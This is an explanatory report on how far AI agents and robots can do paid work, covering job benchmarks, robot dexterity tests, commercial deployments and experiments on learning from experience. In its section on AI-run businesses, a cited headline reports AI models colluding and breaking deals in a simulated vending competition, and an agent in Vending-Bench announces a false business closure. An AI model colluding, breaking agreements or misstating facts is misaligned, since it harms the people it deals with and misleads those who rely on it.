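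APEX-Agents is closer to Epoch AI's test, because it recreates a whole workplace instead of giving the agent a prepared set of files. Data Phoenix reports that the best models reached only about 24% accuracy at launch, and that most attempts produced a wrong answer or none. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, attributed much of the difficulty to information being spread across tools such as Slack and Google Drive. An agent writing a legal memo in such an office first has to work out which of several documents is current, a step it can skip in a test that supplies only the right one.

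*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. It argues that the most capable models will have most of their impact in a few fields, and that many ordinary tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. The paper's own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra led the benchmark in November 2026, despite poor results in software engineering.

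GDPx is a poor guide to how much of all paid work agents can do, because it deliberately leaves out fields where Kan and colleagues expect less impact. Choosing fields by their share of the economy makes more sense for that purpose. GDPx may still be a good guide to where companies will pay for the best models.

### Do good results on tasks mean that agents can do jobs?

Brand and Burnham, who reviewed tests of this kind for Epoch AI in February 2026, expected agents to become more economically useful as they improved on the tests. But they considered the tasks "too self-contained to indicate full automation", according to the report's summary as quoted by Longterm Wiki. In a test, the agent is given a clear request, the relevant files and a definition of success. People in jobs spend much of their time finding or working out these things themselves, so an agent could do well on the test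 and still need a person to prepare its work.

Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out the conversations in which a freelancer and a client work out what needs to be done. Mazeika and colleagues got each brief from the professional who had already completed the project, to ensure that it contained enough information to do the work. A real client's first message might say only that a ring should look "more elegant". The professional would have to ask what that meant, and might have to explain that the stone the client wanted would not fit the existing setting.

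The same problem affects much shorter work. An Epoch AI essay on why AI had not taken over email describes a message about a possible job that AI could not write without information about whether the person was interested and when they were free. For a follow-up to an earlier conversation, AI lacked information about what the two people had discussed. In both cases, the missing information was a bigger obstacle than the writing itself.

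Giving agents access to this information solves only part of the problem. An agent can check a calendar to see when someone is free and read meeting notes to learn what people discussed. But there may be no written record of whether the person wants the job, and the person may not have decided. Missing information also cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in Epoch AI's October test had roughly a new employee's background information and still failed.

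Companies can also reorganize work to make it more self-contained, as they often do when they outsource it. The small company that needs a monthly financial report could write down how it records refunds and which supplier tends to bill twice. Writing these instructions takes time, but the company can reuse them every month. This works less well for one-off projects, or when nobody knows in advance what will matter.

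Epoch AI's argument has less force for freelancers, whose work already comes in separate projects. The freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had averaged 89 previous jobs and 2,341 hours on Upwork, or about 26 hours per job. They still had to find clients and agree on what to deliver, but an agent that could complete most of their projects would compete with them directly. It would compete less directly with an accountant who has worked at one company for ten years, because much of the accountant's value comes from knowing that company.

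A low score on self-contained tasks is therefore stronger evidence about jobs than a high one. An agent that fails with a complete brief and the right files is unlikely to succeed when it has to find them itself. In January 2026 Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers behind the Remote Labor Index, told The Washington Post that current models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs". The best published rate was then 2.5%, so his conclusion was fairly safe. Now that the rate is 41.3%, the index alone is no longer enough to support that conclusion, and the case against full automation depends more on the parts of a job that the index leaves out.

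## What can robots do with their hands?

An agent can redesign much of an engagement ring on a computer, but someone still has to cast the metal and set the stone. That work takes dexterity, the skill of handling objects, including control of grip, force and contact. The tasks robots can complete are much shorter than those software agents can. Agents can finish software tasks that would take a person about a week, while robot companies mostly report tasks that last a few minutes.

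### What a hand has to sense

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with anesthetized fingertips. She can still see the matches and feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

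The gripping surfaces of a human hand contain about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Together they measure force, slip, friction and texture, according to The Robot Report. People use this information to adjust their grip, squeezing harder when an object is heavy or slippery, or when its weight is far from their fingers.

A simple case shows why friction matters. Two fingers pressing on opposite sides of a glass can hold it up only if

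2μ*N* ≥ *mg*

Here *N* is the force from each finger, *m* is the mass of the glass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the coefficient of friction. If the glass weighs 300 grams and μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger needs more than 7 newtons. A camera can show that the glass is wet, but it cannot measure μ. A robot could squeeze everything hard to be safe, but it would crush soft objects such as raspberries.

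A robot also has to react quickly. A dropped glass falls 5 centimeters in a tenth of a second and 44 centimeters in three tenths. The company Physical Intelligence builds robot foundation models, which are large models trained on data from many robots and tasks to turn images and instructions into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that plans a second of movement at a time on most of its robots. The model carries out 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of each plan before switching to a newer one, which is fast enough to straighten a shirt but too slow to catch a falling glass.

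π0.7 receives images from up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, but nothing from touch sensors. Cameras lose sight of an object when the robot's own hand gets in the way, or when the object is at the bottom of a bag. Wrist cameras help with the first problem, and Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, has put cameras in its robots' palms.

### Where a robot fails at folding laundry

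A towel has no fixed shape for a robot to memorize and no single correct place to grip. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a slight slip of a finger can make the cloth bunch up or fall. The robot has to find an edge in a crumpled heap, pinch it, lift it, find a corner, spread the cloth, fold it and smooth it out.

When a robot picks up a towel, the pinch is a common point of failure. The fingers may close on nothing or pick up two layers instead of one. A person would feel the mistake immediately, but a robot that relies on cameras may not detect it until the towel comes up the wrong way.

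The right way to pinch cloth also depends on the robot's arms. Physical Intelligence collected most of its folding data on small, light arms, and the people operating them often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. When π0.7 controlled a larger, heavier pair of arms, it gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited those arms better.

Weave, a company that runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat, reports its results in a post by Physical Intelligence (2026). When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the early training of its π0.6 model, the robots missed at least twice in a row 42% less often per load, and remote staff had to step in half as often.

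A robot can often see that it has missed and try again. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in a demonstration of Helix 2.5, a model Figure released in September 2026, the robot failed to pick up the last toy on the floor, then succeeded from a different angle. But retries and careful movements take time. The same robot needed more than five minutes to fold four towels, or over 75 seconds each. If a person takes ten seconds per towel, the robot took at least seven times as long.

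Other failures need a different plan instead of another try. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions problems its partners ran into, such as an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a factory part that landed in the wrong position. People usually addressed these problems by demonstrating the task, retraining the model and using the next failures to decide what to demonstrate.

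### How well do robots do in tests?

Figure tested Helix 2.5 by renting 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and having robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes the rules. The robots had learned all three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. Tidying a room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure.

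In a blind evaluation, Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because some homes must have been harder than others.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the robots look less capable at individual movements than they are. A robot that puts away each toy with 96% reliability would put away all 14 only 56% of the time, though the homeowner would probably still be pleased with 13.

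The table compares the Helix 2.5 results with those for π0.7.

| Model and task | What was new to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, familiar tasks | Little | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot | The task, or doing it with that robot | 60% to 80% |
| π0.7, folding a shirt with large arms | Doing laundry with those arms | 80% |
| Helix 2.5, three household chores | The home and the objects | 56% |
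| Figure's comparison model, same chores | The home and the objects | 9% |

The comparison model had the same task-specific training as Helix 2.5 but had not first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behavior. The rise from 9% to 56% probably overstates what Index adds in practice, because the comparison model started with random weights, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from an existing vision-language model. Helix 02 needed data from the site where it would work, and Helix 2.5 matched its success rate there with half as much task-specific data. So robots failed at these chores fairly often even in a familiar place.

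The familiar tasks for π0.7 included making espresso, building boxes and peeling vegetables. This single general model matched models that Physical Intelligence had specially trained for each task, and it was faster at folding laundry and building boxes. However, Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the training data is so large and varied that it may contain skills related to the "unseen" tasks.

π0.7 could do some short new tasks when simply asked, such as scooping rice into a cooker. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer that way, which took up to five minutes and had several stages. But it succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, and the researchers then used those instructions to train a second model that could give them without the person.

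In an early air fryer experiment, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent half an hour improving its explanation of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*. A failed test may therefore reflect poor instructions, but a household that buys a robot won't have a research team to rewrite them.

Companies chose the tasks in all of these tests. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more independent method. A researcher at one of seven universities sets up any scene, writes an instruction and requests two models from a central server without learning which ones they are. The researcher runs both models from nearly the same starting arrangement, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100 and picks a winner. The group made 612 comparisons among seven models.

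RoboArena combines the results with a formula like the one for chess ratings. In its simplest form, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

where *a* and *b* are the two models' ability ratings. RoboArena's full version also adjusts for the difficulty of the task, since two models may tie simply because the task was too easy or too hard for both. The resulting ranking was closer to that of an exhaustive test than the usual method, in which one laboratory runs a fixed set of tasks.

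Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine worked on both RoboArena and π0.7, but hiding the models' names limits the risk of bias. The bigger limitation is that a ranking doesn't show whether the top-ranked model is good enough to use, since a model could win most of its comparisons while failing most of its tasks.

Scores on public benchmarks can be much lower than company results. Multiverse Computing, which makes compressed AI models, reported in December 2026 that π0.5 scored 20.5% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark and that its own smaller version of the model scored 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The result is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, because Multiverse had an interest in showing an improvement and π0.5 dates from April 2025, but it does show how much a robot model's score depends on who chooses the tasks.

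### How much paid work do robots do?

Millions of robots already do useful work with very little dexterity. Five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Most don't need to adapt to irregular objects such as crumpled towels, because factories present each part in the same position every time.

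Packaging has changed for similar reasons. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and robots' suction cups evolved together, until suction became the fastest and easiest way for a robot to grab a soft package. A warehouse can rearrange physical work so that it takes less skill, just as a company can write down its accounting rules for a software agent.

The newer models are for work that is harder to standardize. The table shows three deployments.

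| Robot and site | Work done | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW factory in South Carolina | 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours | Not part of BMW's published totals |
| Ultra's robots with π0.6, customer's warehouse | About 165 items packed per hour | 96.4% autonomy over one full shift |
| Weave's robot with π0.6, laundromat | Folding customers' laundry | 92% of the time without help |

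Salvador gives the BMW figures, and Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives the packing rate and the laundromat figure. Ultra's robots took about 22 seconds per item. Figure's robot handled a part every 50 seconds on average, although the factory's pace may have set that rate. It positioned the parts for welding, with extra safety barriers around it, so the work was much more orderly than packing customers' orders.

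At 92% autonomy, a robot needs about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift. If Ultra also measured autonomy as a share of time, its 96.4% would mean about 17 minutes. One person can look after several robots, but fewer than dividing the shift by these times would give, because robots may need help at the same moment. If each of ten robots needs help at random 3.6% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time, rising to about 19% if each needs help 8% of the time.

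A small rise in autonomy can therefore save a lot of labor, as long as someone is available to help. People still supervise these deployments, but they can do it from another building. The figures come from companies with something to sell, and Ultra's comes from a single filmed shift, which may have been better than average.

People are still faster than humanoid robots in factories, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The slower speed may not matter if a robot costs little and can work all night, but it does if the robot holds up a production line.

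Robotics companies' revenue has lagged behind their publicity. Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouses, had $174,362 in revenue in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). About eight warehouse workers would earn that much in six months at $20 an hour. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and shipping does not start until 2027. Investors were discussing a $20 billion valuation for Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue yet, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (October 2026).

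Sales figures can overstate how useful the robots are. More than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research estimates in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, and most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025, but that only a few thousand were doing work and buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

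There are signs of broader use. Robot.com had nearly 40 wheeled humanoids in commercial operation at about a dozen customers by June, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). Sacra's *figure ai* reports that Figure has gone from a pilot at BMW to 40 of its newer robots at the same factory. A robot with a good model can still break down, and Figure redesigned the forearm and wrist electronics after reliability problems in the pilot.

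The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Home robots are further behind. 1X advertises its $20,000 home robot, NEO, as having basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise more complicated chores. The buyer has to count the expert's time as part of the cost and may have to let a stranger see inside the house.

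### Why driverless taxis can work alone for longer

Robots can work in public for hours without a person directing each movement. Driverless taxis carry passengers through busy cities, and remote staff only advise when a car gets stuck. In Brooks's view, people now expect these cars to drive in cities as well as humans do, and humanoids will have to match humans at handling objects.

A robot hand has to touch things, and what happens when it does depends on friction, weight and stiffness, which are hard to see. Driving is also hard, and a mistake can kill someone, but a self-driving taxi has to avoid contact with everything except the road. It can leave some room for error, and its cameras and other sensors can measure most of what matters, such as the distance to a cyclist and how fast the gap is closing.

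Stopping is also a more useful fallback for a car than for a robot hand. If the road ahead is confusing, a taxi can often slow down or pull over while it waits for advice, but a robot gripping a wet glass too loosely will drop it even if its arm stops moving.

Robots can handle physical contact autonomously when the task doesn't require precision. Actor, one of Physical Intelligence's partners, uses an autonomous wheel loader to scoop material into a dump truck at a commercial site, with no operator in the machine. The bucket pushes against the ground with great force, but it doesn't matter exactly where each stone lands. Robots have more trouble with contact that has to be precise than with working for a long time in the physical world.

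### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Brooks published his essay in September 2025, when Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a dataset of first-person video from homes, based on the idea that a robot shaped like a person can copy what people do. Brooks thinks training on such videos will not produce dexterity, for three reasons.

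First, video shows where people's fingers go, but not what they feel, such as how hard they are pressing or when something starts to slip. Second, the best-known successes of machine learning relied on decades of work on recording the right signals. Engineers already knew how to turn speech into frequency bands and images into grids of pixels, but no one has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Third, companies train robots to go straight from what the sensors detect to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

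Brooks concluded that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but he has also spent decades building humanoids.

A commenter on Hacker News challenged the second reason, objecting that modern vision models start from an array of pixels, which is close to a camera's raw output. Brooks had partly anticipated this, pointing out that researchers built knowledge of vision into the networks themselves. But even a model that needs no specially prepared data can't learn about forces that the data doesn't record, so the first reason doesn't depend on the second.

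The 2026 results suggest that a model can infer more about force from images than Brooks implied. π0.7 peels cucumbers and makes espresso with cameras and two-finger grippers, a type of hand that dates from the 1960s. Brooks had pointed to a "robot Olympics" proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, a set of tasks that any eight-year-old can do. By December 2025, Physical Intelligence had trained a model to do several of them, and π0.7 later made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a shirt inside out without special training for either task.

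Helix 2.5 is more direct evidence for Figure's approach, since training on human behavior greatly improved its results in unfamiliar homes. But this mainly shows that robots can use a learned skill in a new place. Holson had already explained why robots can fold towels without a sense of touch. A simple pinch is enough, the robot can see whether it is holding the cloth, and an error of one to three centimeters does no harm. Figure tested its approach on chores that robots could do even if Brooks's argument is correct.

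Loading a dishwasher is a harder test because the racks leave only centimeters of room and the dishes can be slippery or fragile, as Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* notes. Helix 02 has completed a four-minute loading task without human help, but Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras among the model's inputs. Its success is therefore evidence that robots can improve, but not that they can do so without touch. Figure moved toward Brooks's view of what a robot needs by adding these sensors.

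Touch hardware is improving too. According to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*, the Singapore company Sharpa makes a hand with more than 1,000 sensors in each fingertip. A human fingertip has about as many receptors, although they are of several kinds that respond to different things. Such a hand could make touch data much easier to collect, but most existing videos of people would still lack it.

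The shirt-folding experiment with π0.7 offers a rough way to separate the model's limits from the hand's. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced human operators to fold shirts by remote control with the same large arms, which none of them had used for that task. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7. People who fold shirts with their own hands hardly ever fail, so the arms, grippers and remote controls must account for much of the difficulty. A better model alone might not have helped π0.7 much, though the operators would probably have improved with practice.

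Brooks's forecast about profitable deployment still holds. Humanoids now do paid work at BMW and elsewhere, which is more than "pure fantasy" would suggest if read strictly, but no company in these deployments has shown that its humanoids earn more than they cost. A better test of the argument about touch would use tasks that people do badly with numb fingers, such as lighting a match, fastening a small button or finding a key at the bottom of a bag. Robots could become very good at handling towels, toys and sheet metal while people kept doing the assembly work that depends on touch.

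## How well do software agents and robots learn from experience?

Learning on the job, meaning lasting improvement at a particular role through doing it, makes an experienced employee more useful than an equally skilled newcomer. For example, an accountant who has spent a year at one company might know that the owner never reads past the first page of a report. AI models learn a great deal before deployment, but most learn far less from the work itself.

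Software agents and robots face partly different obstacles.

| | Software agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Vast amounts of text and code | Few recordings that pair video with movements |
| Cost of a trial | Computing, often a few dollars | Robot time, plus a person to supervise and tidy up |
| Speed of practice | Thousands of copies at once, unless the outside world sets the pace | Real time, except in simulation |
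| Feedback | Exact for code, vague or slow for judgment tasks | Results are often visible, but few robots record touch |
| Cost of a mistake in practice | Usually none, because the company can restart the copy | Wear, breakages, possible injury |
| Does a lesson last? | In stored notes, or in the next version of the model | Mostly in the next version of the model |

### Why a working model stays the same

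A model's weights are the numbers that turn its input into output. Training adjusts them, and the company then normally freezes them, so they don't change as customers use the model. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) explains why companies rarely update a working agent's weights. Each update needs training infrastructure and a new round of performance and safety tests. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training badly damages abilities the model already had. For example, a model trained on one company's ledgers might get worse at writing emails. Many customers also share the same weights, so a rule learned from one company could be applied to others where it is wrong.

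An agent can still learn if the scaffold around the model changes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, writes learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is whatever the scaffold has stored, *e* is the latest experience and *U* is the update procedure. If the weights are frozen, anything the agent learns has to be stored in *s*.

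The simplest way to store a lesson is to leave it in the context, the text the model receives at each step. If the owner explains in the morning how to record refunds, the agent can follow the rule all day. But the context has a maximum length, and it doesn't carry over to a new session. An agent can also write notes, such as a file of rules to read before starting work. Once the notes are too long to read in full, the scaffold can search them and add only the relevant passages to the context, a technique called retrieval.

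Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes a memory system, tested notes and retrieval together on 97 simulated requests to a bank. The agent attempted each request four times and after each attempt wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that". All the agents, including one without memory, could search about 700 policy documents. When Mistral Large was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the agent without memory. The ratio was 2.6 when it was also given the correct actions after a failure.

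These gains are probably larger than a real bank would see, because the agent got the same requests again. Even so, the corrections often failed to help. The agent without memory never solved 84 of the requests, and the agent with corrections solved only 22 of those. On each of the other 62, it received the right actions after its first failure and still failed three more times.

Notes written by one model also helped another. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude's rose by about 7 points with Mistral's notes. A company that switches models might therefore keep some of what its old agent learned.

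### How much does this limit matter?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce it. They rewrote transcripts, picked clips to post and helped write essays, and Patel rated them five out of ten. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), he argued that the main problem was that the models never improved on this starting level, whereas human editors learned what the audience liked by noticing many small things.

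Patel doubts that better instructions from users can replace practice. If a saxophone teacher sent each student away after one mistake and gave the next student written notes on what went wrong, no student would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel found that a model could pick up a writing style during a session but lost it when the session ended. Claude Code, which summarizes long sessions to save space, sometimes undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

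Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job matters but objected to the idea that reinforcement learning is fundamentally different from human learning, since people also notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Greenblatt thought that AI models are worse at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each example, but that these are differences of degree and models are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that some other weakness usually held agents back first. In 2025, agents could not match a person given three hours for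 a programming task, mostly because they got confused.

Progress since then supports this last point. Software agents have gone from completing tasks of a few hours to completing tasks of about a week, although their weights still don't change while they work. But METR compares agents with people who are new to each task, so we can learn little from its results about how much an agent loses by staying unfamiliar with the work.

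In another reply, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. In this forecast, AI companies would first retrain their models weekly on records of real work, then daily, while AI-assisted research found a better method.

Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, argues that Patel had difficulties because he did not use the tools fully. That may be true, but if 100 hours of effort is not enough to get good transcripts, many companies would rather hire an editor. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less skeptical than Patel, partly because in Mowshowitz's experience, a problem stays solved after he has worked out how to get AI to handle it. This works for procedures that someone can write down, but less well for judging what an audience enjoys.

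In December 2025, AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use particular programs, such as Excel. According to *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, this training would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills at work, and if they couldn't, human-level AI was not close. This argument leaves out the advantage of copying. Teaching one accountant a rarely used program might not be worth the cost, but a company that teaches a model once can sell the skill to every customer. Patel expected progress to be gradual and thought AI would take another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do.

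Starting from scratch also takes an agent less time and money than it takes a person. An agent that has to work out every month why the ledger is short may still finish in a few minutes for a few dollars, while a human newcomer might need an afternoon. Forgetting does more harm when the agent can't find the information again, for example because a customer mentioned it once on the phone.

### Do agents use what they have learned?

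An agent may do well on a series of tasks because it learns from them or because it was good at them to begin with. To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared each agent with a copy that started afresh on every problem. They measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and may make up to 15 exploratory searches for each. Its score is the share of those searches it leaves unused. Suppose an agent uses 12 searches per question without experience and 9 with it. Its score rises from 20% to 40%. If the maximum score is 100%, its gain is 20 of a possible 80 points, or 25%.

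The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, also had a gain of about 25%, averaged across six kinds of work. When the same model kept its own notes instead, the gain was 18%. This fits Patel's complaint that summaries lose something, although none of the six tasks depended on taste. Agents also tended to stick to early mistakes. In the database task, the tables changed halfway through, and agents had to drop rules that no longer worked.

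Experience mainly helps more recent agents work faster. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that remembered earlier problems led copies without those memories by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

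Half an hour was long enough for the fresh copies to catch up. A head start would matter much more in work where each attempt takes weeks. But Qin and colleagues also gave agents relevant lessons directly, and this changed how the agents started and searched without consistently improving their final results. This finding and the bank experiment both suggest that remembering a lesson and using it well are separate abilities.

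Models learn much more from an explanation with working code than from an answer alone. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated teacher teach models a calculation, then tested them on the same calculation with new numbers. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when given an explanation and working code, but 6% when given only the answer to the first problem. All seven models did worse without the explanation and code, by 32 to 90 percentage points. A company that tells its agent "this total should be $312 lower" may therefore need to explain why, which takes time from someone who already knows.

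*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to ordinary office work. It has 120 series of five assignments. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23% of the series, even with feedback and a second try. It cost about $720 for the 378 assignments it reached, or $1.90 each. The same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in one scaffold and 17% in another. Nobody ran fresh copies of the agents, with no experience of the earlier assignments, for comparison, so the scores combine learning with existing skill.

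### Can an agent run a business for months?

An agent running a small shop can learn what sells, which suppliers are reliable and when to reorder. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early simulation of a vending machine, one run went wrong after about 18 simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its stock as delivered while it was still on the way. It wrote to a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and then complained when the daily fees continued.

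Newer models can usually keep a simulated business going, but they are far from running it well. Andon Labs, which makes the Vending-Bench simulation, estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in a simulated year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). When three agents ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). The true gap could be smaller, because competition lowers profits and nobody has actually earned the $63,000. Luck also affects the results, because language models write the suppliers' replies in Vending-Bench and the replies vary from run to run, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a rival simulation.

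*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger simulation built from a real company's sales records. An agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, paying for each restocking visit. It has to infer from its own sales what customers want. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan in cash and stock, compared with 211,000 for a simple program with fixed rules. The other four models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000.

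In 13 of the 15 runs, the business's daily growth was slower near the end than near the beginning, though it should have been faster if the agent was learning. Weather, holidays and old stock could account for part of the slowdown, but some mistakes also recurred. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash requested four deliveries of four units each when the warehouse held only three. The simulator rejected the requests and the agent corrected them. Five days later, the agent made the same four requests and corrected them in the same way.

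An agent's final profit can hide such differences. In a year-long vending simulation by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 earned $5.69 a day in the first three months and $7.67 a day in the last three, while Kimi K2.6's daily earnings fell from $5.89 to $2.86. Kimi still made a profit of nearly $2,000 over the year.

Trials in real businesses have produced more anecdotes than useful data. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs put the machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office for Project Vend, and that within a year the idea had spread to shops and cafes. Futurism reports that an agent with $1,000 in a newspaper's offices bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Claude Opus 4.6 later did much better in simulation, but it was a new model, so the improvement doesn't show that any agent learned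 from running a shop.

Andon Labs gave an AI agent $100,000 and a three-year lease to run Andon Market, a store in San Francisco. The agent hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that people still greet customers and restock the shelves. Learning from a real store is also slower than learning from a simulator, which can repeat the Christmas season thousands of times, while Andon Market will have only three before its lease ends.

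### How robots learn

Most robot foundation models learn from demonstrations. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Training then adjusts the model to predict the operator's next movement. Collecting demonstrations this way is slow, because an operator may have to fold a towel hundreds of times.

A robot that only copies demonstrations has trouble when it makes a mistake. If its hand drifts a centimeter from the usual path, the cameras may show a scene that no demonstration included, and the next movement may be worse. An operator can help by taking over at that point and demonstrating how to recover.

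Robots can practice in a simulator without an operator and without breaking anything. This works well for flying and walking, but the roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says it works badly for handling objects. Friction depends on tiny features of a surface, and materials bend slightly where they touch, so a simulation that looks right can still be wrong. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water instead of carrying it.

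The alternative is to practice on the real machine. Figure's robot needed 75 seconds per towel. At that speed, 10,000 attempts would take one robot 26 eight-hour days, and someone would have to crumple the towels again each time. A software company, by contrast, can run 10,000 attempts at a coding problem at once.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced Recap, a method for learning from such practice, and used it to train a model named π\*0.6. The robot starts from demonstrations and then attempts the task itself, while an operator corrects some of its mistakes. A second model learns from these attempts to estimate how close the robot is to success at any moment. If an action improves the robot's prospects more than expected, Recap labels it as good. The robot's model trains on labeled actions, both good and bad, and when deployed it produces the kind labeled good.

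On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled how many the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. The project's tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Physical Intelligence collected the robot's attempts, retrained the model and installed the new version, so the robot did not learn while it worked. *AI 2027* imagined a similar process for software. The company has since moved from specialized models towards a general one, π0.7.

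### Is there a 100,000-year data gap?

Goldberg (2025) argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that robots are far short of data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The estimate is plausible. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 11 trillion words, a person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 87,000 years to read them.

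The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots had collected together in less than a year. At that rate, matching the language data would take 100,000 years. Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long and thinks general-purpose robots will arrive eventually, but the calculation is an argument against expecting them in the next few years.

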